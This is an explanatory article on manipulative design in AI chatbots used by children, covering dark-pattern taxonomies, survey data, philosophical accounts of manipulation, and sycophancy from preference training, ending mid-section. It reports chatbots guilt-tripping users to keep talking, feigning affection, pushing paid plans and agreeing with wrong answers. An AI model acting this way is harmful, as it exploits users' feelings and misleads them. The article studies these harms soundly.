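# Manipulative and persuasive design in AI products, and how it is identified and restricted

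## Chatbots, design patterns and the children who use them

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The user types or speaks, and a large language model, a statistical system that has learned the patterns of human writing from a very large amount of text, produces the reply. JCOTS's *Snapshot* (2025), a briefing for members of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, links chatbots' appeal to this humanlike conversation, which also leads people to form relationships with them.

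Companies now offer chatbots as search tools, tutors, friends and toys. In each role, design decisions affect what users believe, disclose, buy or do. Persuasive design is any design intended to influence these things, fairly or unfairly. A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, steers users against their own intentions or interests, usually for the provider's gain. Many dark patterns work by manipulation, which means bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. Many children use these products while their understanding of other people's motives is still developing.

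### From buttons to sentences

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website features that trick people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't. Early examples were part of a page's layout, such as an extra item slipped into the shopper's basket or a countdown timer that made an ordinary offer look scarce. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, attributes the effect of the extra item to inertia and that of the timer to people's habit of overvaluing whatever is running out.

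Inertia can also work in people's favour. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the name "nudge" to steering that leaves people free to choose otherwise. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM (2023), gives the usual example of a retirement plan that enrols workers by default, which leads more of them to save. The pre-filled basket also relies on inertia, but for the shop's benefit.

Designers used wording to steer users well before chatbots could hold a conversation. In confirmshaming, they phrase a refusal to make the user feel bad, as when the only way to decline a discount is a button reading "No thanks, I prefer paying full price". Other products used an on-screen character to urge the user towards a particular action. In 2024 Alberts and colleagues catalogued pushiness, mothering and misjudged tone in interfaces that behave like people. *AI-Powered Deception* (2025), a commentary from the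 Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, described dark patterns emerging in ChatGPT and Claude as well as in character-based services such as Replika and Character.AI.

Hiniker and colleagues use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for conversational designs that exploit the impulse to build and maintain relationships so that the user serves the product's interests. In their chat logs, users worry about a nine o'clock curfew, and companion chatbots give answers like "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." The chatbot steers the user through its wording, so there is no button to redesign.

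Manipulative design is harder to study in a chatbot than on a web page. A web page shows much the same trick to every visitor, and a researcher can take a screenshot of it, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person and may answer the same prompt differently the next day. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't help users much either. Hiniker and colleagues summarise decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers and confided in them while insisting that they knew the computer was not human.

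### Five families of dark patterns

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, Center for Democracy & Technology, May 2026) is the fullest catalogue so far, listing 37 patterns in five families.

| Family | How it steers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Defaults and prompts draw out, and keep, more personal information than the user meant to give | Meta AI assured a tester that a secret was safe with it, although company staff may read chats |
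| Informationally misleading design | The user gets a false or lopsided idea of what the product is, knows or can do | Replika's app promised "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Features prolong use beyond what the user intended | Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days |
| False social and emotional connection | Simulated feelings, memories and agreement build attachment | A companion chatbot discusses a film it "watched" |
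| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Pressure or concealment surrounds spending | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to need a paid plan |

Joshi and colleagues built this taxonomy from dark patterns that researchers had already named on websites, in games, on social networks and in virtual reality. They discarded those with no bearing on chatbots and worked out how each of the rest could appear in a conversation. Their examples come from press reports, public documents and their own trial prompts, so the taxonomy shows what can happen and, for most entries, what has happened at least once. They did not measure how common each pattern is, though for guilt appeals they cite a count by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in which companion chatbots responded to 37% of attempted goodbyes by appealing to guilt or fear of missing out. They knew of no company that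 times its appeals to a user's vulnerable moments and no chatbot that demands payment not to delete a user's saved memories, which are two of the nastier patterns in the taxonomy.

Some entries stretch the term. When a tester asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room, which the taxonomy classifies as prompting users to overshare, though a competent human decorator would ask the same thing. The list also includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), though it is hard to see what a provider gains from them. Joshi and colleagues partly answer this objection by grading the entries. They want companies to avoid guilt appeals, hidden purchases and the targeting of vulnerable users, but say role-play or a cute avatar may be fine if the user chose it and can switch it off.

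### How a chatbot product is made

Dark patterns in older software were mostly somebody's decision. With chatbots that is less certain, and the reason lies in how companies assemble them.

A developer starts by training a *base model* to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Dark patterns can get in at this stage without anyone planning them. Human writing contains sales patter, love letters and quarrels, so a model trained on it can fluently produce a guilt trip. It can also pick up prejudices. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues in which language models favoured an in-group and disparaged outsiders.

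The next stage is *preference training*, in which the developer adjusts the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. People often like agreement, so the model can drift into flattery that nobody asked for. Something similar may happen with shopping advice. Liang and colleagues (2025), whose work the taxonomy also draws on, found that this training can push a model to recommend a product even when its internal assessment is negative or unsure. A company could also encourage such behaviour deliberately by rewarding replies that keep people talking.

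The provider then writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can set the model's name, personality and forbidden subjects. One line is enough to make the model act like a jealous girlfriend or promote the premium plan. Vaguer instructions are riskier than they look, because a model told to be warm and keep the conversation going may become clingy in ways the provider didn't foresee.

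*Memory* lets a chatbot carry details from one conversation into the next. This is useful when a tutoring chatbot remembers which fractions a pupil got wrong, but it also lets a companion chatbot bring up a user's past loneliness just as they are about to log off.

Older manipulative design patterns survive in chatbot interfaces. ChatGPT at one point showed a pop-up suggesting a break after a long session. Joshi and colleagues point out that "keep chatting" was a large black button, while the way out was small plain text reading "This was helpful".

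Last, the *business model* determines which of these results a company has reason to fix. Subscriptions, message limits and advertising all bring in more money when users stay longer or become more attached. Users in one of Hiniker and colleagues' studies said their companions started arguments that used up their free messages, so they had to pay or watch an advertisement to continue. The users could not tell whether anyone had designed the companions to do this.

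Joshi and colleagues argue that design choices matter even when a model generates the conversation, because some platforms show patterns that others do not. This inference is reasonable but inconclusive, since platforms also differ in their underlying models and users. Some cases were plainly accidents. In Hiniker and colleagues' study of people with AI partners (not a study of children), one participant had been using Claude for everyday tasks when it added an acknowledgements section to an essay, thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession and began a relationship with it. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is very unlikely to have planned this. Unwanted behaviour can also persist despite a company's good intentions, because training meant to remove it sometimes fails.

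### Kinds of product

*Companion chatbots*, such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, offer an ongoing personal relationship, and attachment is the product itself. *General-purpose chatbots*, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take on almost any task. *Educational AI products* are tools for teaching or learning, such as a chatbot tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Schools often pick them, so pupils may have little choice about using them. *AI toys* are dolls, plush animals or small robots with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model. They require no reading or typing, so children too young for the other products can use them.

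Teenagers interviewed for EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network's study of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request), said ChatGPT was like having their own teacher. Social media companies have also built chatbots into apps that children already had. Katarina, a 15-year-old in Serbia, came across Snapchat's My AI after an update and found it "kind of weird". She said, "I don't know who I'm writing to."

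### How many children use them, and for what

EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries in 2025, and 72% had used generative AI in the past month. The share rises from 45% among 9- and 10-year-olds to 86% among 15- and 16-year-olds. By country, it was 40% in Ireland and 94% in Austria. Czechia's figure is 100% in every age group, which looks like a quirk of the data, but the average would still be about 70% without it.

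Schoolwork was the children's most common use of generative AI. About a third had used it to explain or summarise a text, and a third to write something for school. A quarter had asked it what to do, watch, listen to or buy, which is probably the use most open to commercial steering. Fifteen per cent had talked to it about their worries. The figure was 24% in Italy and 3% in Ireland.

American figures look similar. In a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Courthouse News reports that 64% of the same 1,458 teenagers used chatbots, about three in ten did so daily, and 54% had used them for help with schoolwork.

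The most detailed recent data on children's use of different AI products come from France, where YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents between 24 and 30 June 2026 for interface, a Berlin non-profit. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. In the same age group, 56% used some type of generative AI weekly, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026). Sixteen per cent regularly used AI companions and 23% regularly used AI inside social media, although most of these services bar under-13s in their terms. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI at all, 14% confided in it.

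YouGov also found that 92% of teenage users said they spent longer than they would like on at least one of the tools. That figure pools several kinds of product, including voice assistants, so the comparison between products is more informative. 59% of companion users felt this way, compared with 57% of those using AI inside social media and 45% of general-purpose users. This ranking is consistent with the idea that design for engagement matters, but does not prove it. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, against 38% of all the teenagers, but as Galissaire points out, unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

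The problem may also be milder in France than in some other countries. Digital Wellness Lab (2026) compared teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States and found that the French were the most sceptical of AI and that it played the smallest part in their daily lives.

Parents overestimate some of their children's uses of AI and underestimate others. Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)*, which draws on a Common Sense Media survey of 12- to 17-year-olds across the European Union, shows that 47% of parents believed their children made images or videos with AI, while 27% of the children said they did. For looking up information, the figures were 39% of parents and 56% of children.

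Estimates of intimate use depend heavily on the question. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly one in two respondents discuss intimate or personal matters with chatbots, far above the 12% to 15% in the surveys of children. But the respondents were aged 11 to 25, so many were adults, and "personal matters" covers much more than emotional support. Figures on outright harm are rare, but *Talking to machines*, from the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, found that 20% of children who had used an AI assistant or companion had experienced potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions, and 32% had shared personal or potentially sensitive information.

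### What children understand about persuasion and machines

Most research on how children recognise persuasion concerns television advertising. A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 2004 that children under about seven or eight generally do not grasp that advertisements are meant to persuade them, and that those under four or five often cannot tell advertisements from programmes. In a Dutch study, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2010) found that most children could recognise an advertisement as well as an adult by nine or ten, but that twelve-year-olds still understood its purpose less well than adults did.

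Understanding advertising also does not fully protect children from it. Rozendaal and colleagues argued in a 2011 paper that a child may know what advertising is for and still not use that knowledge in the moment, because stopping to think takes self-control that is still maturing, and because much advertising appeals to feeling. Chatbots probably make it harder both to understand advertising and to use that understanding. A television commercial has a beginning, an end and a product in it, whereas a recommendation halfway through a friendly chat is not clearly separated from the rest of the conversation. No one has yet shown at what age children reliably spot such a recommendation.

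The best-known experiment on whether children take a talking machine for a person used a robot. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. An experimenter then ordered the robot into a closet while it protested. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with a secret. Fewer of the 15-year-olds thought so, but many still did. The children knew that Robovie was a robot, and most credited it with an inner life anyway, which suggests that a label reading "this is an AI" would leave much of the attachment in place.

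Robovie had a body and a person chose its words, so the result does not apply directly to text on a phone. Evidence on today's chatbots is more limited. EU Kids Online suggests that younger children, and those with weaker digital skills, may be more inclined to trust generative AI's answers because they come quickly and seem tailored to them. But its interviews covered only 13- to 17-year-olds, and the children most likely to own a talking toy are much younger.

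## What manipulation is, and how it differs from persuasion, deception and coercion

Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and whether a chatbot is persuading a child or manipulating her depends on where that line is drawn. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each lights up some practices and leaves others in the dark. A designer who thinks manipulation is hidden influence may add a notice explaining what the chatbot is trying to do, while one who thinks it can be open pressure will remove any message in which the chatbot pleads with the user.

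### Five ways to keep a pupil working

Suppose a twelve-year-old wants to stop practising fractions the evening before a test, and a chatbot tutor tries to keep her going.

*Rational persuasion* means openly influencing a person by giving them relevant facts and reasons they can weigh. The tutor could point out that the student got six of the last ten questions wrong and that half the test is on fractions.

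*Nudging* could mean opening the next exercise automatically while keeping the exit button in plain view, so she is still free to stop. Some nudges manipulate and others don't, depending on how they work. Defenders of nudges argue that a screen has to show something, so choosing what it shows cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) gives a good counterexample. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival off the train as the doors close.

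*Deception* causes a false belief. The tutor could tell the girl that everyone else in her class has finished, when it has no information about them.

*Coercion* leaves a person no acceptable alternative, usually because of a threat. The tutor could threaten to delete the only copy of the student's coursework. She would give in because she understood her situation.

An AI product could manipulate a twelve-year-old who is studying fractions for a test by telling her, "I'll be so sad if you leave me now." The message bypasses her reasoning about the test and exploits her reluctance to hurt anyone. It gives her no information about fractions, as persuasion might, and threatens no penalty, as coercion would.

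The categories overlap. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation and points out that real conversations mix fair and unfair influence. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client about her body in the same session.

Defining manipulation as any influence between rational persuasion and coercion is too broad, because that would include dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. Defining it as influence that bypasses reason is also difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a strict reading of "bypassing reason" covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, while a loose one counts every appeal to feeling as manipulation, including a frightening picture on a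 cigarette packet. The main philosophical accounts try to avoid these problems.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the most influential account, on which manipulation is hidden influence. It affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This fits much of what worries people about software. If a companion app waited until a user's messages turned gloomy before offering her a subscription, she would have little chance of noticing. The account also separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both open. It remains current in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing a chatbot's tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden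 from the user.

Klenk asks whether manipulation requires hiding the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message came about. If it requires hiding how the message came about, any AI-written text not labelled as such would be manipulative, however fair its contents.

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, and *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) builds on it. Mike does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He is not at all subtle about it, but Janice feels terribly guilty and cancels the trip.

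A chatbot can do the same. A teenager might say goodnight to her companion chatbot and get the reply that it will be lonely all night without her. She knows it is a program and that the company earns more when she stays, but she still feels guilty and stays for another twenty minutes.

If manipulation must be hidden, the teenager has not been manipulated. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept this kind of conclusion. In their view, a person who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist it but doesn't, in which case she has acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits the teenager well. The message contains no threat, and she does not regard the chatbot's loneliness as even a bad reason to stay. She stays because of a feeling she thinks is silly.

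Other defenders say that manipulators hide their motive rather than their influence. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield that they keep their intentions deniable. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, lists perceived deniability as one of three components of manipulation, along with an intention and an incentive to change someone's decision. But a teenager who manipulates a parent by nagging for a new phone conceals nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects. The companion's user likewise knows the company's motive.

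Klenk also objects that if secrecy is essential to manipulation, an act stops being manipulative once its target sees through it, even though the manipulator has done nothing differently. This objection does not depend on intuitions about examples. Requiring secrecy would also shift responsibility towards the victim and make educating users, instead of restraining companies, the obvious policy. This is especially awkward for products used by children, which would become less manipulative whenever a child became more suspicious.

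The guilt appeal that its target sees through is therefore good evidence that manipulation need not be covert. Covertness still matters, because people can't easily resist what they haven't noticed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the law's key terms, sensibly treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

### A faulty belief, desire or emotion

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from certain ideals. On this account, people ideally attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the facts and draw attention to what matters.

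This explains how people manipulate each other without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knew what he wanted, but his sulking makes her give his preference more weight than she should. The lonely companion fits the same pattern. The teenager's beliefs are all correct, but her guilt is misplaced because she has wronged nobody.

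Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether an act is manipulative. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as influencer-centred because it judges the act by what the influencer thinks the target ought to believe, want or feel. On that account, a preacher who terrifies people with a hell he sincerely believes in would not be manipulating them. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. The choice matters for chatbots because it is far from clear that a language model has any view about what its user ought to feel.

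Pressure that causes no faulty belief, desire or emotion is the hardest case for the view that manipulation works by inducing faulty states of mind. Suppose a chatbot asks a user for the tenth time whether she wants to upgrade, and she pays two pounds to make it stop. She is right that paying will end the requests, her annoyance is reasonable, and two pounds may be a fair price for some peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail among the tactics that seem manipulative without obviously involving a faulty state of mind.

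Noggle tries to include pressure in the newer "Mistake Account", published in 2025, by arguing that it gets people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This covers a user who pays and immediately regrets her weakness, but not one who calmly decides that paying two pounds is the cheapest way out.

### Indifference to good reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. The influence is manipulative even if the target has excellent reasons, because the manipulator would have used the same method without them.

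Klenk applies this test to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The notifications are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they remind users why meditating is worthwhile, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to raise usage. The test is well suited to systems that select whatever message keeps people online, and by this test the companion's guilt appeal is manipulative whether or not the teenager sees through it.

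The indifference account counts too much else as manipulation. A job candidate who puts on a suit wants to impress, and probably gives no thought to whether the suit reveals a reason to hire her. Klenk uses this example against a rival definition, but it seems to be a problem for the indifference account too. Klenk accepts that very many ordinary sales would count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This is consistent, but it makes the word less useful, because a regulator who had shown that a chatbot was manipulative would still have to show why that was wrong.

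Perhaps no definition can cover both trickery and pressure without also covering things like wearing a suit to an interview. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks manipulation is a cluster of features, none essential, so that cases shade gradually into innocent influence. Barnhill recommends naming the particular feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This is probably the most workable advice for chatbots, because reviewers can check a transcript for attempts to make the user feel guilty for no reason, or for a tenth request for money, without first defining manipulation.

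### Can software manipulate without intentions?

One objection to calling a language model a manipulator is that it may produce a guilt trip only because its training made such sentences likely. On this view, no manipulation has taken place in such a case.

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence her in a certain way.
2. A chatbot has no intentions.
3. So a chatbot cannot manipulate anyone.
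4. People can manipulate someone through a chatbot, but only if they intend the influence in question.
5. When a guilt appeal emerges from training, nobody at the company intended it.
6. So nobody has manipulated the user.

The steps follow from one another, which means that a critic has to reject a premise.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation requires intention, and so does *Manipulation and the AI Act*. One example that supports this view is a very tall man who may intimidate people just by standing there, though nobody would say he manipulates them. But human manipulators often have no clear plan. Marcia Baron, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives neglectful relatives extravagant gifts as a way of making them feel guilty, although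 she never consciously intends this. Small children also manipulate their parents well before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, challenge the claim that software has no intentions by using a definition of intent that doesn't require consciousness. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They discuss one formal version, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an action is intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected it to serve its goals at least as well as any of them.

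This is hard to check, because researchers cannot easily read a language model's goals or its picture of the world. It is more practical to change the consequences of a behaviour and watch whether the behaviour adapts. If an AI companion dropped its guilt appeals with users who found them off-putting and tried jokes instead, it would look more like a system pursuing longer conversations than one repeating a stock phrase. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses the same notion of intent to separate a systematic pattern from a chance remark.

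Carroll and colleagues also use causal diagrams to examine incentives, meaning what training rewards. Arrows in these diagrams run from a system's actions, through their effects, to its reward. For a companion chatbot trained to prolong conversations, one path would run from a plea at bedtime to the user's guilt, then to a longer chat and a higher reward. Because the path passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. Rewards that depend on behaviour over weeks give it more opportunity to do so than rewards for a single reply.

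A developer can look for such paths before release, which is better than guessing at motives. However, an incentive does not prove manipulation, since the model may never learn the behaviour that would be rewarded. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, for example by copying a guilt trip from its training text, so Carroll and colleagues recommend examining the whole training set-up, including the data.

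Another answer looks to the people behind the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation, even if they never wanted it. On this view, nobody has to intend the particular influence. This also fits how companies work. A firm may not have planned for its AI companion to make users feel guilty, but if it finds these appeals in its logs and keeps them because usage is up, it can hardly call them an accident. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for unintended behaviour.

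Other definitions judge a message by its effects rather than by anyone's mental states. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and time to reflect. Tarsney argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily do. El-Sayed and colleagues also leave out intention, defining manipulative output as output likely to change what people believe or do by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The drawback of judging by effects is that innocent mistakes can count as manipulation. On Tarsney's definition, a chatbot that gets a train time wrong and makes someone miss her interview might have manipulated her.

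The argument from intention shows at most that a chatbot does not deserve blame in the way a scheming person does. Some philosophers therefore call its influence "manipulation-like", though the distinction makes little difference to users, such as a teenager still using a chatbot at one in the morning.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds.

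Manipulation and bad outcomes can each occur without the other. A chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she might go on to develop an eating disorder. That outcome is terrible, but the chatbot treated her as someone capable of judging for herself. In the fractions example, the tutor's plea, "I'll be so sad if you leave me now", might well help the girl get a better mark. On this view it still wrongs her, because the tutor kept her there by playing on her kindness.

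El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of persuasion because its outcomes vary from person to person. Encouragement to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can rarely predict whom it will harm, but can inspect the methods of persuasion its model uses. Manipulation also makes bad outcomes more likely, because people tend to choose worse when they cannot think a choice through.

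Not everyone agrees that manipulation is harmful in itself. The common view is that it is always or usually wrong to some degree, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner. He may be justified, though an honest approach would still have been better. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people constantly use it to soothe insecurities and smooth over awkwardness. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. These are serious objections to a blanket ban, but they do little to justify an AI companion that pleads with a child at bedtime, because the pleading doesn't protect anyone from harm.

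Outcome harm is hard to establish. As Carroll and colleagues explain, one common approach compares a person with how she would have fared without the influence, but people change anyway. The comparison is especially hard for children, who change faster than most people. A thirteen-year-old who becomes withdrawn after a year with an AI companion might have become withdrawn without it.

Researchers have begun to measure both harms indirectly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the frequency of manipulative cues (*propensity*) as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour (*efficacy*) as a proxy for outcome harm. A plea that the user dismisses raises propensity but not efficacy, so propensity includes attempts that don't affect the user's judgement. The EU AI Act, by contrast,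 ties its ban to significant harm.

### Three hard cases

Accounts of manipulation are more useful for judging behaviour that might be kind, manipulative or both than for behaviour few people would defend, such as a chatbot lying to a child to sell her something. The less clear cases include a tutor that praises effort to keep a child working, an app that sends a daily reminder to practise, and a companion chatbot that says it missed the user.

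| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for effort | Manipulative if the child could not easily discover that the praise is there to keep her working | Manipulative if it gives her a false idea of how she is doing | Manipulative if the tutor would praise her just as much when carrying on did her no good |
| Daily reminder | Not manipulative, unless the app secretly picks moments of weakness | Not manipulative, unless it stirs up groundless guilt or worry | Depends on whether its designers wanted to show her a reason to practise or merely to raise usage |
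| "I missed you" | Manipulative if she takes it for real affection, but not if she sees what it is for | Manipulative if it invites a false belief or misplaced sympathy | Manipulative if its purpose is to bring her back, whatever her reasons |

Whether the tutor's praise is manipulative depends on its details. A true comment such as "You tried three methods before you found one that worked" helps the child understand how to learn, but she learns nothing from "You're amazing!" after every click. El-Sayed and colleagues list praise among the features that build trust and rapport, and observe that trust makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. A fair version of the tutor would also let her stop, without giving warmer compliments whenever she tries to leave, since those would no longer be about her work.

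The reminder is the easiest to defend. Its purpose is obvious, it contains a fact (she has not practised today), and she may have asked for it. Only the indifference account raises a serious objection, because the same words could come from a designer who cares about her piano playing or from one who cares about daily user numbers. It seems odd that an identical message would be manipulative in one app and harmless in another. The test may really be detecting a company that will do something worse when the polite reminder stops working. The wording can also affect whether a reminder is manipulative. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A practice reminder in that tone would be an attempt to shame her into playing.

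The companion's "I missed you" is the worst of the three. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so such statements always risk deceiving. Some people are less sure that machines lack feelings, but even they have grounds to doubt this statement. A typical companion chatbot runs only when it has a message to answer or send, so there is no reason to think it missed the user between messages.

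The best defence is that the user knows she is taking part in a fiction. People enjoy films that make them cry, and Carroll and colleagues warn against definitions of manipulation so broad that they include an emotional story. This defence seems right for an adult who has set up a role-play and opened the app to continue it. It is much weaker when the sentence arrives as a notification while she is doing something else, because she has not chosen to return to the fiction at that moment, as someone opening a novel has.

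### When reasoning is still developing

A person's reasoning can be bypassed only if they are able to reason about the matter at hand. A four-year-old cannot weigh the long-term value of healthy teeth, so a father who turns brushing into a game does not bypass a judgement she would otherwise have made. Much of this parental steering is still manipulation on Klenk's account, because parents often choose a method that works over one that reveals a reason, but Klenk suspects that it is often permissible.

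This permission does not automatically extend to companies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people in it. A father is responsible for his daughter's welfare and hopes she will one day brush her teeth without the game, whereas a company that earns money from her attention may have a reason to keep the game going.

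One way to set a standard is to ask what the child can understand now, which means the same message may be fair to an adult but manipulative to a child. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in language or technical terms the audience cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion and veer into manipulation. By that standard, accurate subscription terms in legal English give a nine-year-old no fair basis for a choice. Whether influence is hidden also depends on the audience. A mother can recognise a sales pitch when the six-year-old beside her may not yet know what advertisements are for. And if pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, as in Noggle's newer account, it should work more easily on children, who have less self-control.

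Another standard is what the child would endorse when she is older. Education often relies on a similar standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that later makes her better at thinking for herself. But a company could defend almost anything by predicting that the child will be grateful as an adult, and a product she uses for years will help shape the adult who is supposed to judge it.

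It is safer to go by what the child understands now, and this standard is easier for a tutor to meet than it may seem. "Two more and you've finished the page" is a real reason to continue, and most six-year-olds can follow it. "I'll cry if you stop" might get just as many sums done, but it gives the child no reason to do them.

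## Flattery and excessive agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic tutor can fail a child without pressuring her, by telling her that a wrong answer is right. Suppose the twelve-year-old practising fractions writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor replies that the answer is 5/6, but when she types "I'm pretty sure it's 2/5", it apologises and agrees with her.

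Agreement is sometimes appropriate. If the girl had been right, the tutor should have backed down. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Its automated grader first labels the claim as valid, invalid, contested or a matter of personal experience, among other options. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

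Politeness and warmth concern how a reply is phrased, so a reply can have both whether it agrees with the user or corrects them. "You've set out your working clearly, which makes the slip easy to find" is a polite and warm correction, and the praise is deserved if the working is clear. A curt "Yes, 2/5" is sycophantic if it confirms a wrong answer to please the user.

A chatbot can also flatter a user while contradicting what she wrote. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it has disagreed with her but still told her what she hoped to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy. It is harder to check than arithmetic because there is often no agreed right answer.

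Whether sycophancy is manipulative depends on the account of manipulation. It is manipulative on Noggle's account if the flattery gives a student a false idea of how well she is doing, and on Klenk's if training favoured agreement because users like it, regardless of whether the users were right. An AI tutor that agrees with a student because it misread her question has made a mistake but has not manipulated her.

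### How training rewards agreement

Preference training usually has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *preference model*, which gives any answer a score, or reward.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

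In this procedure, only the rater can check whether an answer is true. A rater who shares the user's mistake, or enjoys being agreed with, passes a preference for agreement on to the chatbot.

Even a slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two answers 55% of the time. Developers commonly turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal *e* raised to the power of A's reward minus B's. The more agreeable answer's reward is therefore higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

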